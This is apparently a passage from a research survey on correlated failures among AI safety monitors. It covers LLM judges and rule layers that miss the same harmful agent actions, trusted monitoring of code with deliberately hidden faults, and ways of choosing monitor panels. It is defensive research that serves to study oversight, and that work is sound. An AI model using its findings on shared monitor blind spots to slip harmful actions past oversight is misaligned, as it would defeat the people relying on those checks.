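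Ghanem applies the same formula to a pair in which one AI system writes code and another checks it. Here θA is the chance that the writer introduces a flaw, and θB is the chance that the checker misses it. If both learned from the same code, the checker may be worst at spotting the flaws that the writer tends to produce. To test this, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio above 1 would mean that the two systems' failures are correlated. Ghanem presents the idea as a hypothesis and reports no new measurements. The test would also suit a monitor that shares a lineage with the model it watches.

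### Separating difficulty from a shared mechanism

If two monitors miss the same cases more often than the product of their individual miss rates predicts, those cases may be hard for any monitor, or the two monitors may share a weakness, such as the same gap in their training data. The joint miss rate is the same either way, but a developer who wants to lower it needs to know the cause, because replacing one monitor with a differently trained one helps only if training was the problem.

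One way to separate the two is to give every case a difficulty score and compare cases with similar scores. Yang scored each case by the share of monitors that missed it, leaving out the pair under study because their joint misses would otherwise count as evidence that the case is hard. Within each group of similarly difficult cases, the analyst multiplies the two monitors' miss rates, then averages the products over the groups. The share of the excess that this calculation reproduces is attributed to difficulty.

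Alotaibi and Ahmed used a statistical model with a random intercept for each harmful request, which is an unobserved number that raises or lowers every safeguard's odds of failing on that request. Estimating how much these numbers vary lets an analyst calculate the correlation that difficulty alone would produce between two safeguards' failures and compare it with the observed correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack twice with no safeguard present. The two runs tended to succeed on the same requests, and they treated that correlation as the level that a pair of safeguards would have to exceed.

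Neither method gives a single correct split, because difficulty can't be observed directly. In the example with easy and hard cases, difficulty causes all of the excess joint misses. But an analyst who didn't know which cases were hard might score them by whether one other monitor from the same population missed them. The analyst would then attribute only 64% of the excess to difficulty, or 78% using two other monitors. The rest would look like the effect of a shared mechanism, though none exists, because a score based on so few monitors puts some hard cases among the easy ones. Adding a rule engine to the language-model judges that supplied the score also changed Yang's estimates. The rule engine's misses were a poor guide to which cases were hard for the judges, so including them made the score less informative.

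The error can also go the other way. If the monitors that supply the score have the same gap in their training data as the pair under study, they will miss the same cases, and the analyst will label those cases difficult even though a monitor with different training might catch them easily. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the difficulty of an input always depends on the process used to develop the software versions. The score therefore measures difficulty only for the kinds of monitor the analyst had available.

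## How often different language models make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee's model gives a reason to expect separately built monitors to miss the same cases, but it doesn't predict how often. Language model benchmarks are a good source of data on this because they record many models' answers to the same questions. Most of the questions concern science, law or the meaning of a text, and no attacker chose them.

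### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the average pair matched 60% of the time. Each question there has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

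Models can give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, even if they have nothing in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often one that looked attractive.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than an average pair. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, picked the same option on 99.9%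 of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These figures measure whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two monitors that label actions either harmful or harmless always agree when both miss a harmful action, because the only wrong answer is "harmless". Judging whether monitors fail independently also requires knowing how often both are wrong about the same case, which these figures don't measure.

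### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that covers both parts. It starts from the observed agreement between two models, corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and divides by the largest correction possible:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

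Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement of 89.2% gives a similarity of (0.892 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.4. For equally accurate models giving yes-or-no verdicts, this similarity equals the error correlation φ. With more than two options, the full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gave to every option.

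Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but Goel and colleagues did not establish its cause.

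Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to pick the better of two responses. Five small models with downloadable weights were right 66% of the time on average, with a mean φ of 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right 92% of the time, but their mean φ was 0.56. On a dataset about the safety of responses, the same three models were right 71% of the time and φ was 0.60.

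*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, is only weak evidence against the trend that stronger models share more mistakes. It found the largest overlap in failures among the weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the rest. However, it measured overlap as the number of questions that both models failed divided by the number that at least one failed, and this ratio rises with the failure rate even when models fail independently. Two models that fail independently on 80% of questions score 0.67, while two that fail independently on 10% score 0.05.

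Hossain and colleagues also found that errors by a leading model and errors by a small one were almost uncorrelated, with a mean φ of 0.07. This makes it tempting to pair a strong monitor with a weak one. The formula for two monitors shows what such a pair would gain and lose. Take a strong judge that errs on 8% of cases, and add either another strong judge (φ = 0.56) or a weak one that errs on 34% (φ = 0.07):

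| Second judge | Share of the first judge's errors on which the second disagrees | Share of all cases on which the second wrongly disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 3% |
| Weak | 55% | 30% |

The weak judge exposes more of the strong judge's errors, even though it is wrong four times as often. But it also raises ten times as many mistaken objections, which someone has to sort through, so correlation is only one factor to consider when choosing a second monitor.

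### Judges give higher scores to models like themselves

A monitor may also share mistakes with the model it watches. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was particularly large for models from the judge's own company.

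Goel and colleagues used a setup closer to monitoring. Nine judges read free-text answers from 39 models and decided, without an answer key, whether each was correct. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the two models got only 41% and 51% right on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation between similarity and score, but it was still clear, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge.

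Excluding a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough, because judges also tend to give higher scores to other models that make mistakes similar to their own, whoever built them. These correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

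Kohli's study, the source of the earlier example of nine models failing together on 51 of 1,000 questions, gives the most complete picture of a panel. The models came from seven families. Each question asked whether one statement implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct, and Kohli deliberately included equal numbers of questions that had divided the annotators and questions they had found clear.

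The nine judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and the average φ between pairs of judges was 0.39. By Kish's measure, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates who voted independently, their majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real panel's. On two other sets of language questions and a set of comparisons between responses, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

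More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. One standard method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, and another gives more weight to judges that did well on questions with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any of the four datasets. A third method, which uses the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Dropping a judge often helped more. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were highly correlated with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

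Difficulty explained little of the gap. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and it accounted for 6.8% of the gap with three levels of difficulty and 13.5% with ten. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty. If judges made the same mistakes only because some questions were harder, this would have left φ unchanged, but φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

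However, this measure captures only what is hard for people, and some questions may be easy for people but hard for every language model. Hossain and colleagues had a similar problem because they measured difficulty by their small models' errors, which shows only what is hard for small models. After they adjusted for this measure, the correlation among leading models was 0.47. Kohli's result rules out human disagreement as the main explanation, but the models may share a weakness from training or struggle with the same kinds of question for some other reason. "Contradiction" was the correct answer to only 16.5% of the questions, but wrongly choosing it accounted for about half of the errors on the 51 questions that all nine judges got wrong, which suggests a shared bias.

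The human annotators did better by the same measure. Ten of them were worth 5.8 independent votes on these questions, and 4.8 and 4.0 on the two other sets of language questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison favors people because their majority answer was treated as correct, so a model that avoided a mistake most people made was marked wrong. Kohli also had no records of individual annotators and drew ten labels at random from the pool for each question, which hides any tendency of particular people to err together across questions.

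### Different companies and different kinds of judge

Using models from several families only slightly reduces shared mistakes. In Kohli's panel, φ averaged 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 independent votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same questions.

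Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a larger drop in correlation between models from different families, but little or no reduction in shared errors. They tested 15 models on true and false claims and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one kind of probe reading the models' activations, the correlation (φ) was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest were the overlap expected by chance, given how often the models were wrong.

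The same study compared probes with the models' written answers. Probes accepted fewer of the same false claims (9.1% compared with 13.3%) because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated. A developer may well benefit from adding a probe to a stack of monitors, but can't assume its errors will be independent just because its input isn't text.

A decision model is a classifier that takes a written question with a list of permitted answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five scored texts that people had also scored against the same written criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models had given the same wrong answer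 in 96% of cases. Independent errors would have produced about 50%, allowing for how often each model gave that wrong answer elsewhere. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

Shared mistakes make cascades less useful when a decision model keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the others to a language model. The decision model's confident errors never reach the language model, which would mostly have repeated them anyway. Cascades that started with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the thresholds using the test data. The cascades did save money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much to run as Jev.

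There are reasons to interpret the 96% cautiously. Where several people had scored the same text, they disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of these "errors" may be defensible answers. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. The designs are also less separate than they look. The Decider is a retrained version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and an OpenAI model labelled some of its training data. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data.

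### Finding shared errors through contradictions

All of these studies needed correct answers to find the shared errors. An operator usually doesn't have correct answers, because an action that every monitor clears normally gets no further review. Gorbett and colleagues worked out how much an operator can learn without them.

Each claim is paired with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", so that exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and anyone can see this without knowing arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore the minimum rate at which they make the same mistake.

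The check fails when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as if both were right. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of these they also both accept the true claim, and in the other 4 they both reject it. The check finds the 6 shared errors and misses the 4. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no statistic computed from the unlabelled verdicts can recover those 4 without further assumptions, because swapping which claim is true would leave every verdict the same.

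How much the check reveals depends on the models. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for a tendency to answer yes, it revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% of those made by probes. Training a model to answer consistently makes the check less effective, because it removes the contradictions without necessarily removing the errors.

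For a monitor, the paired claims might be "this action is within the agent's instructions" and "this action goes beyond the agent's instructions". The check would expose two monitors that answer yes to every claim, but it would miss the most worrying kind of shared error, in which both monitors confidently and consistently classify a harmful action as harmless.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' activations to rank claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, and about 65% of the time on new datasets. Guessing would give 50%. One model's activations worked as well as both models', and a probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did better, at 90% on familiar data. So the detector was finding each model's own errors rather than something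 specific to shared ones. Building a more accurate monitor seems a better use of effort than building a detector for shared errors.

### From benchmark questions to monitoring

Language models' errors have been positively correlated on science questions, language questions, comparisons of responses and essay scoring, including on a safety dataset. The correlation doesn't depend much on wording. When Kohli rephrased the instructions or reversed the order of the answers, the panel was still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9. A claim that two language-model monitors miss cases independently therefore needs measurements to support it.

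The size of the correlation is much less likely to carry over from benchmarks to monitors. Benchmarks usually count all errors together, while the chance that a harmful action gets through depends only on misses. Suppose two monitors each judge 500 harmful and 500 harmless actions, miss 50 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 50 of the harmless ones. If they miss the same harmful actions but flag different harmless ones, the correlation between their errors (φ) over all 1,000 actions is 0.44, and the second monitor catches nothing that the first misses. If they miss different harmful actions but flag the same harmless ones, φ is still 0.44, but the second monitor catches everything that the first misses. Distinguishing these cases requires counting joint misses on harmful actions, as Yang did for monitors of AI agents.

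Voting results also need careful interpretation, because a majority can be wrong even when at least one model is right. Kohli's panel was right by majority on 72% of questions, but at least one judge was right on 95%. On the Colombian law questions, 15 models reached 84.3% by majority vote and the best single model reached 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. A monitor stack that stops an action on any single alarm can make use of a single correct judge, but judges that err a third of the time would raise far too many false alarms.

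How often models all fail together also depends on the question format. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a large pool of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. With multiple choice, there was no question that all the models got wrong, but when they had to write their own answers, they all failed on 10 of the 79. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, which hides joint failures. A monitor that notices nothing suspicious clears the action rather than guessing at random, even though its verdict is also a choice between two options, harmful or harmless. Free-response results may therefore be the better guide to how often monitors all fail together.

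Chen's results also confirm on real models that pairwise correlations don't determine how often larger groups all fail together. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

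Agreement between models can be good evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve the same problems separately. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, the four never all gave the same wrong answer. On a benchmark with ten options per question, they did so on 14.3% of questions. If a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer with probability s, then in Liu's simplest model

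P(all M models agree on a wrong answer) = sᴹ × P(all M models are wrong)

If s is 0.5, four models that are all wrong will give the same answer only once in 16 times, and their disagreement reveals the error in the other 15. When the only possible verdicts are harmful and harmless, s is 1, because monitors that all miss a harmful action all call it harmless. Checking whether the monitors agree therefore can't detect these shared errors.

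Asking one model the same question several times does not provide an independent check on its answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on a graduate-level science benchmark. On questions where at least 80% of the answers were the same, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the questions where they all agreed and on 63.1% of the others, so unanimity was a good sign, but a much weaker one than it appeared. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on AI governance, advises treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel situations as a potential red flag, which goes a little too far, at least on this evidence.

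The same is true when monitors all clear an action. The five monitors in the earlier beta-binomial example each have a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and their misses have a φ of 0.4. If one monitor clears an action, the odds that the action is harmful fall by a factor of about 10. If all five clear it, the odds fall by a factor of about 65, compared with about 95,000 if the monitors' errors were independent.

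## Joint misses measured in monitors of AI agents

Benchmark questions show that language models share mistakes, but not how many harmful actions two monitors both miss. Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring that. One counted joint misses when a set of rules and several language-model judges checked the same agent actions. The other compared 24 models that look for hidden faults in code. Both used fixed collections of cases, so their results don't show how well a stack of monitors would hold up against an attacker who adapts to find its gaps.

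### Rules and judges checking the same actions

Yang used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands and changes to cloud settings. Of these, 560 should be blocked and 379 allowed. The other 180 deserve only a warning, and Yang left them out of the error counts. One monitor was a rule layer of 174 text patterns. The others were four judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each monitor could allow an action, attach a warning, block it or refer it to a person. Allowing a harmful action or only warning about it counts as a miss. Referring it to a person counts as a catch in this table:

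| Pair | Single miss rates | Product | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The product of the individual miss rates is close to the actual joint miss rate for the rule layer and one judge, but for two of the judges the joint rate is almost five times the product. With referrals counted as misses, φ was between 0.33 and 0.60 for every pair of judges, and between −0.03 and 0.05 for the rule layer paired with each judge.

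Multiplication-equivalent layers use the joint miss rate to measure how many independent monitors a combination is equivalent to. By this measure, two judges were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent monitors, and the lowest possible scores given their miss rates were 1.02 to 1.17. The rule layer and one judge were equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09, with lowest possible scores of 1.01 to 1.09. Counting referrals as catches widened the ranges slightly, to 1.21 to 1.57 for two judges and 1.80 to 2.13 for the rule layer and one judge.

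Adding more judges helped only a little. All four together were equivalent to 1.65 layers, and all four missed the same 19 harmful actions. If their misses were independent, their separate miss rates would predict less than one such action. The rule layer caught 17 of the 19.

Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Pairs that combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude model scored slightly higher than pairs of Claude models, but Yang had collected the GPT-5.5 verdicts earlier and under different conditions. A DeepSeek judge's runs were better documented, and its pairs with each of the other four judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, about the same as pairs of Claude models.

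All the judges read the same text, and *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) argues that three judges reading one document amount to a single monitor. But shared text can't fully explain the judges' joint misses, because the rule layer read it too and mostly missed different actions.

### Why independence is still unproven

Seven joint misses are too few to show that the rule layer and a judge fail independently. The 95% confidence interval for their joint miss rate is 0.5% to 2.6%, or from about a third to nearly twice the product of their separate miss rates.

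Yang had planned a formal test in which the data had to show that a miss by one monitor changes the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. No pairing of the rule layer with a judge passed after correction for the number of tests. Three of the four pairs had too little data to pass even if the monitors had been independent. Every rule-and-judge pair met a looser criterion, φ below 0.3, but so did a pair of judges whose misses were clearly correlated, so Yang rejected that criterion.

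The actions came from three collections, and combining them partly hides a positive association between the judges' misses and the rule layer's. Within the collections, the odds that a judge missed an action were roughly 1.7 to 4 times as high when the rule layer had missed it. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they are a reason not to treat the near-zero φ as proof of independence.

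The contrast between the two kinds of pair is better supported, because it appeared again when Yang re-collected the Claude verdicts with fixed model versions. φ was again near zero for the rule layer with a judge and between 0.34 and 0.58 for two judges. The miss rates of individual judges were much less stable. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions in the original collection, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the new one. In the original collection, the service also answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8, usually without notice. A developer who multiplies miss rates may therefore be using figures for a model that is no longer running.

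### What a new monitor adds

Developers usually evaluate monitors one at a time. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ranks 22 language models by each model's miss rate and false alarm rate. The miss rates range from below 10% to about 70%. Such a ranking helps in choosing a single monitor, but it can't show which monitor would add most to a set already in use.

To measure that, Yang took each of the four possible sets of three judges, listed the harmful actions that all three missed, and counted how many of those actions an additional monitor caught. The totals below add the counts from all four sets, so the same action can count more than once. Referrals count as misses.

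| Added monitor | Its own miss rate | Missed actions it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| The remaining judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simpler list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer was no more accurate than a fourth judge but caught about four times as many of these actions. Adding cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the stack, because the judges already caught the actions those rules were good at catching. This is only one set of rules, and other additions might do better, but it shows that a monitor can improve in testing without making the stack safer.

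The rule layer's advantage comes with false alarms. It flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions from two of the collections, and each of the four main judges flagged at most one of those 17. Pairing the rule layer with one of these judges therefore adds at least 16 false alarms to the judge's own.

### When the rules don't cover the cases

The rule layer did well partly because its developers had written rules for many of the test cases. They had tuned the rules on one collection and added more when the second exposed gaps, and the layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in each. On the third collection, which covers areas such as cloud permissions and software supply chains, it missed 46 of 87 (52.9%). *AgentTrust* (2026), a report on the system that contains the rule layer, describes this as a structural limit: rules are fast, inexpensive to run and precise on the threats they were written for,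 but they can't recognize some other kinds, and writing more rules won't fix that.

Even if two monitors fail independently, one that misses 53% of harmful actions will miss about half of what the other misses. On the second collection, the rule layer paired with a judge did significantly better than two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons, but on the outside collection it had the lower joint miss rate in only one of 12.

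Yang also ran the rule layer and the Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from another team. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On the scale where 0 means the greatest possible overlap and 1 means independence, the rule layer paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and two judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rule layer's misses still overlapped less with a judge's misses than two judges' misses did with each other, but they were no longer nearly independent, as they had been on the original actions.

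Another pair of unlike monitors had different weaknesses. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a language-model judge with a statistical monitor that learns what normal agent runs look like and flags runs that depart from them. The judge caught every case where an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases where the agent had taken in corrupted content. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-content cases. The failures were mostly artificial malfunctions, not attempts to cause harm, and the comparison covers types of failure rather than joint misses on individual runs.

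### Counting referrals to a person

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. The other monitors referred between 2 and 17. Whether a referral counts as a catch therefore mattered much more for GPT-5.5 than for the rest, and Yang found five conclusions that depended on it:

| Measurement | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
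| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Joint misses of the three Claude judges that GPT-5.5 caught | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which the rule layer and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang calls all five changes reversals, which is too strong for some of them. For example, GPT-5.5 is less useful after falling from 21 to 13, but it still has some use. All five changes do go in the same direction, however. Counting referrals as catches makes the judge that refers most often look more accurate and more independent than it otherwise would.

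The right count depends on what the person does next, and Yang had no data on that. Human reviewers in Anthropic's test approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If people approved the same share of GPT-5.5's referrals, about 41 of the 47 actions would go ahead. Adding the 8 that GPT-5.5 missed outright gives a miss rate of nearly 9%, close to the rate when every referral is counted as a miss. Reviewers might well be more careful with an action that a monitor has flagged than with a routine request, but that has to be measured too. An operator with no reviewers should count referrals as misses unless the system stops the action while it waits for review.

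### How much difficulty explains

Yang estimated what share of the judges' excess joint misses came from differences in how difficult actions were to catch, scoring each action's difficulty by how many other monitors missed it. When the score used only the two remaining judges, difficulty explained 54% of the excess with referrals counted as catches and 62% with referrals counted as misses. Adding the less informative rule layer to the score lowered these figures to 32% and 48%.

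A better difficulty score might explain some of the remaining 38% to 68%, so that remainder isn't a measure of shared training. Yang tested for one specific shared weakness by checking whether commands in encoded or indirect form were more likely to fool two judges together. They were less likely to, but there were very few joint misses on such commands. The study shows that judges miss the same actions far more often than chance would predict, but it doesn't show why.

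### Twenty-four monitors of different skill

Yang's judges were all fairly capable, so the study can't show how correlation changes as monitors improve. Jha (2026) tested this in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* using trusted monitoring. A cheaper model that the developer trusts scores how suspicious a stronger, untrusted model's work is, and the most suspicious work goes to an auditor.

The 24 monitors came from nine lineages, including Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, and had between 0.36 billion and 32 billion parameters. They scored 1,375 solutions to programming problems, 172 of which contained a deliberate hidden fault. Jha measured a monitor's skill as the average share of faulty solutions it catches across false alarm rates from 0 to 10%. A monitor that scored at random would catch 5%. The worst monitor caught 3% and the best caught 80%. Size predicted skill poorly, and one 32-billion-parameter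 OLMo model caught only 17%.

Jha then measured agreement as the correlation between two monitors' scores on the faulty programs. More skilled monitors agreed more with the other 23, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between a monitor's skill and its average agreement. Agreement averaged 0.04 in the least skilled quarter of pairs and 0.29 in the most skilled quarter.

Noise explains some of this relationship but probably not all of it. Scores that are mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything, so Jha controlled for how widely each monitor's scores varied, which reduced the correlation to 0.65. Leaving out the monitors that did no better than chance gave 0.68.

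These correlations compare monitors' scores, whereas φ compares their misses. Jha also combined monitors by averaging their scores and did not count the programs that every monitor missed. The study is therefore evidence about how to choose monitors for a panel, but only indirect evidence about the joint miss rate of a stack that raises an alarm when any one monitor does.

### Shared signal and shared error

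Two monitors can agree because they detect the same faults or because they make the same mistakes. To separate these, Jha wrote each monitor's score on program i, after putting all monitors on a common scale, as

score(i) = λ × d(i) + e(i)

Here d(i) is how detectable the fault is, λ is how closely the monitor's scores follow detectability, and e(i) is the monitor's own error. If the errors are unrelated to detectability, the agreement between monitors 1 and 2 is

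agreement = λ₁λ₂ + covariance of e₁ and e₂

The λ₁λ₂ term is shared signal, and the covariance is shared error. Three invented pairs show why their sum is hard to interpret:

| Pair | λ of each monitor | Shared signal | Shared error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good monitors with unrelated errors | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Two poor monitors with related errors | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
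| Two poor monitors with unrelated errors | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Agreement is the same for the good pair and the poor pair with related errors. A developer who chose the pair with the lowest agreement would get two poor monitors whose scores are almost all noise.

Shared signal can also cause joint misses, because two monitors whose scores both track how easy a fault is to detect will both give low scores to the subtlest faults. This is another form of Eckhardt and Lee's varying difficulty. A poor monitor avoids this correlation only by also missing obvious faults.

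In Jha's data, shared signal rose with monitor skill, while shared error stayed about the same. Jha also computed each component's rank correlation with the gain from averaging two monitors' scores over using the better monitor alone. The correlation was −0.25 for shared signal and +0.26 for shared error. These nearly cancelled, leaving +0.05 for total agreement. The correlation was negative for signal and positive for error in seven of eight overlapping evaluations.

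The positive figure doesn't mean that shared mistakes help, because the gain depends on how good the better monitor already is, and Jha could not separate that from the two components. Jha also estimated detectability from the other monitors' average scores, and this estimate stopped working when those monitors were all weak. The safer conclusion is that total agreement barely helped predict which pairs would benefit from being combined.

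### Lineage made no measurable difference

Jha found that pairing a monitor with one from another lineage helped no more than pairing it with an equally skilled one from the same lineage. It should have helped more if different training gave monitors different blind spots. Pairs from different lineages caught 0.8 percentage points less on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Each lineage had between one and six monitors, so the study could have missed an effect of up to about one percentage point in either direction.

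Agreement was 0.064 higher within lineages than across them, which could also be chance (p = 0.18). The difference had been 0.104 and statistically significant with 22 monitors, but it shrank when Jha added two more, including a fairly good Mistral model. The earlier Mistral models had performed close to chance and so agreed with almost no other monitors, which made different lineages look more independent than they were. Showing that monitors from different lineages fail differently therefore requires several competent monitors from each lineage.

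### Why low correlation is a poor way to choose monitors

Averaging two monitors' scores did worse than using the better monitor alone, and the loss was larger for more skilled groups. It rose from about 1 percentage point in the least skilled quarter of pairs to 17 or 18 points in the most skilled quarter, and from 3 points to 29 for groups of three. Part of this increase arises because a skilled group usually contains a very good monitor that is hard to beat. Averaging also lets a poor monitor's low score cancel a good monitor's alarm. That can't happen when any single alarm is enough, but a poor monitor then adds false alarms.

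Jha then chose groups of three monitors using a formula that rewards skill and penalizes agreement, and tested them on faulty programs from other sources. With no penalty or a small one, the chosen group caught 72% of the faults. The group chosen with a large penalty caught 44%, and the one chosen only for low agreement caught 7%, barely more than random scores would. The best single monitor, chosen in advance for its skill, caught 73%. Penalizing only shared errors, rather than all agreement, did no better.

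Ordinary question answering has the same problem. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) examined a measure that rates two models as more diverse the more often at least one is wrong. Across three sets of questions, the measure's rank correlation with the models' average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99, so it mostly measured how often the models were wrong. On those sets, a majority vote of three models beat the best of them in 10%, 5% and 1% of combinations.

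Other researchers have found that varied ensembles of monitors usually beat a single monitor of similar cost. Both findings can be true because their baselines differ. An ensemble can beat the monitor a developer would otherwise have used without beating the best single monitor available. Jha, for example, wrote six prompts for one small model. The model caught 15% of the faults with the standard prompt and 23% with the best combination of prompts, but it also caught 23% with the best single prompt.

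Ensembles also look better when nobody knows in advance which member is best. When Kim picked the best model on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won more often, but still in only 16%, 13% and 3% of cases. Jha's results suggest that ensembles help most when their members are weak, but the largest monitor had only 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current models might behave differently.

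### Accuracy and correlation together

Yang's results seem to favor choosing monitors that work differently, while Jha's seem to favor choosing the most skilled. A formula in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), a study of how language models combine, shows how the two fit together. Suppose one monitor misses a share p₁ of harmful cases and a second, no more accurate, misses p₂. The share of all harmful cases that the second monitor catches after the first has missed them is

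p₁ × (1 − p₂) × (1 − φ/φmax)

The three factors are the room left for improvement, the second monitor's accuracy, and how far the overlap between its misses and the first monitor's falls below the maximum possible. A developer who looks only at accuracy or only at correlation ignores one of the last two factors.

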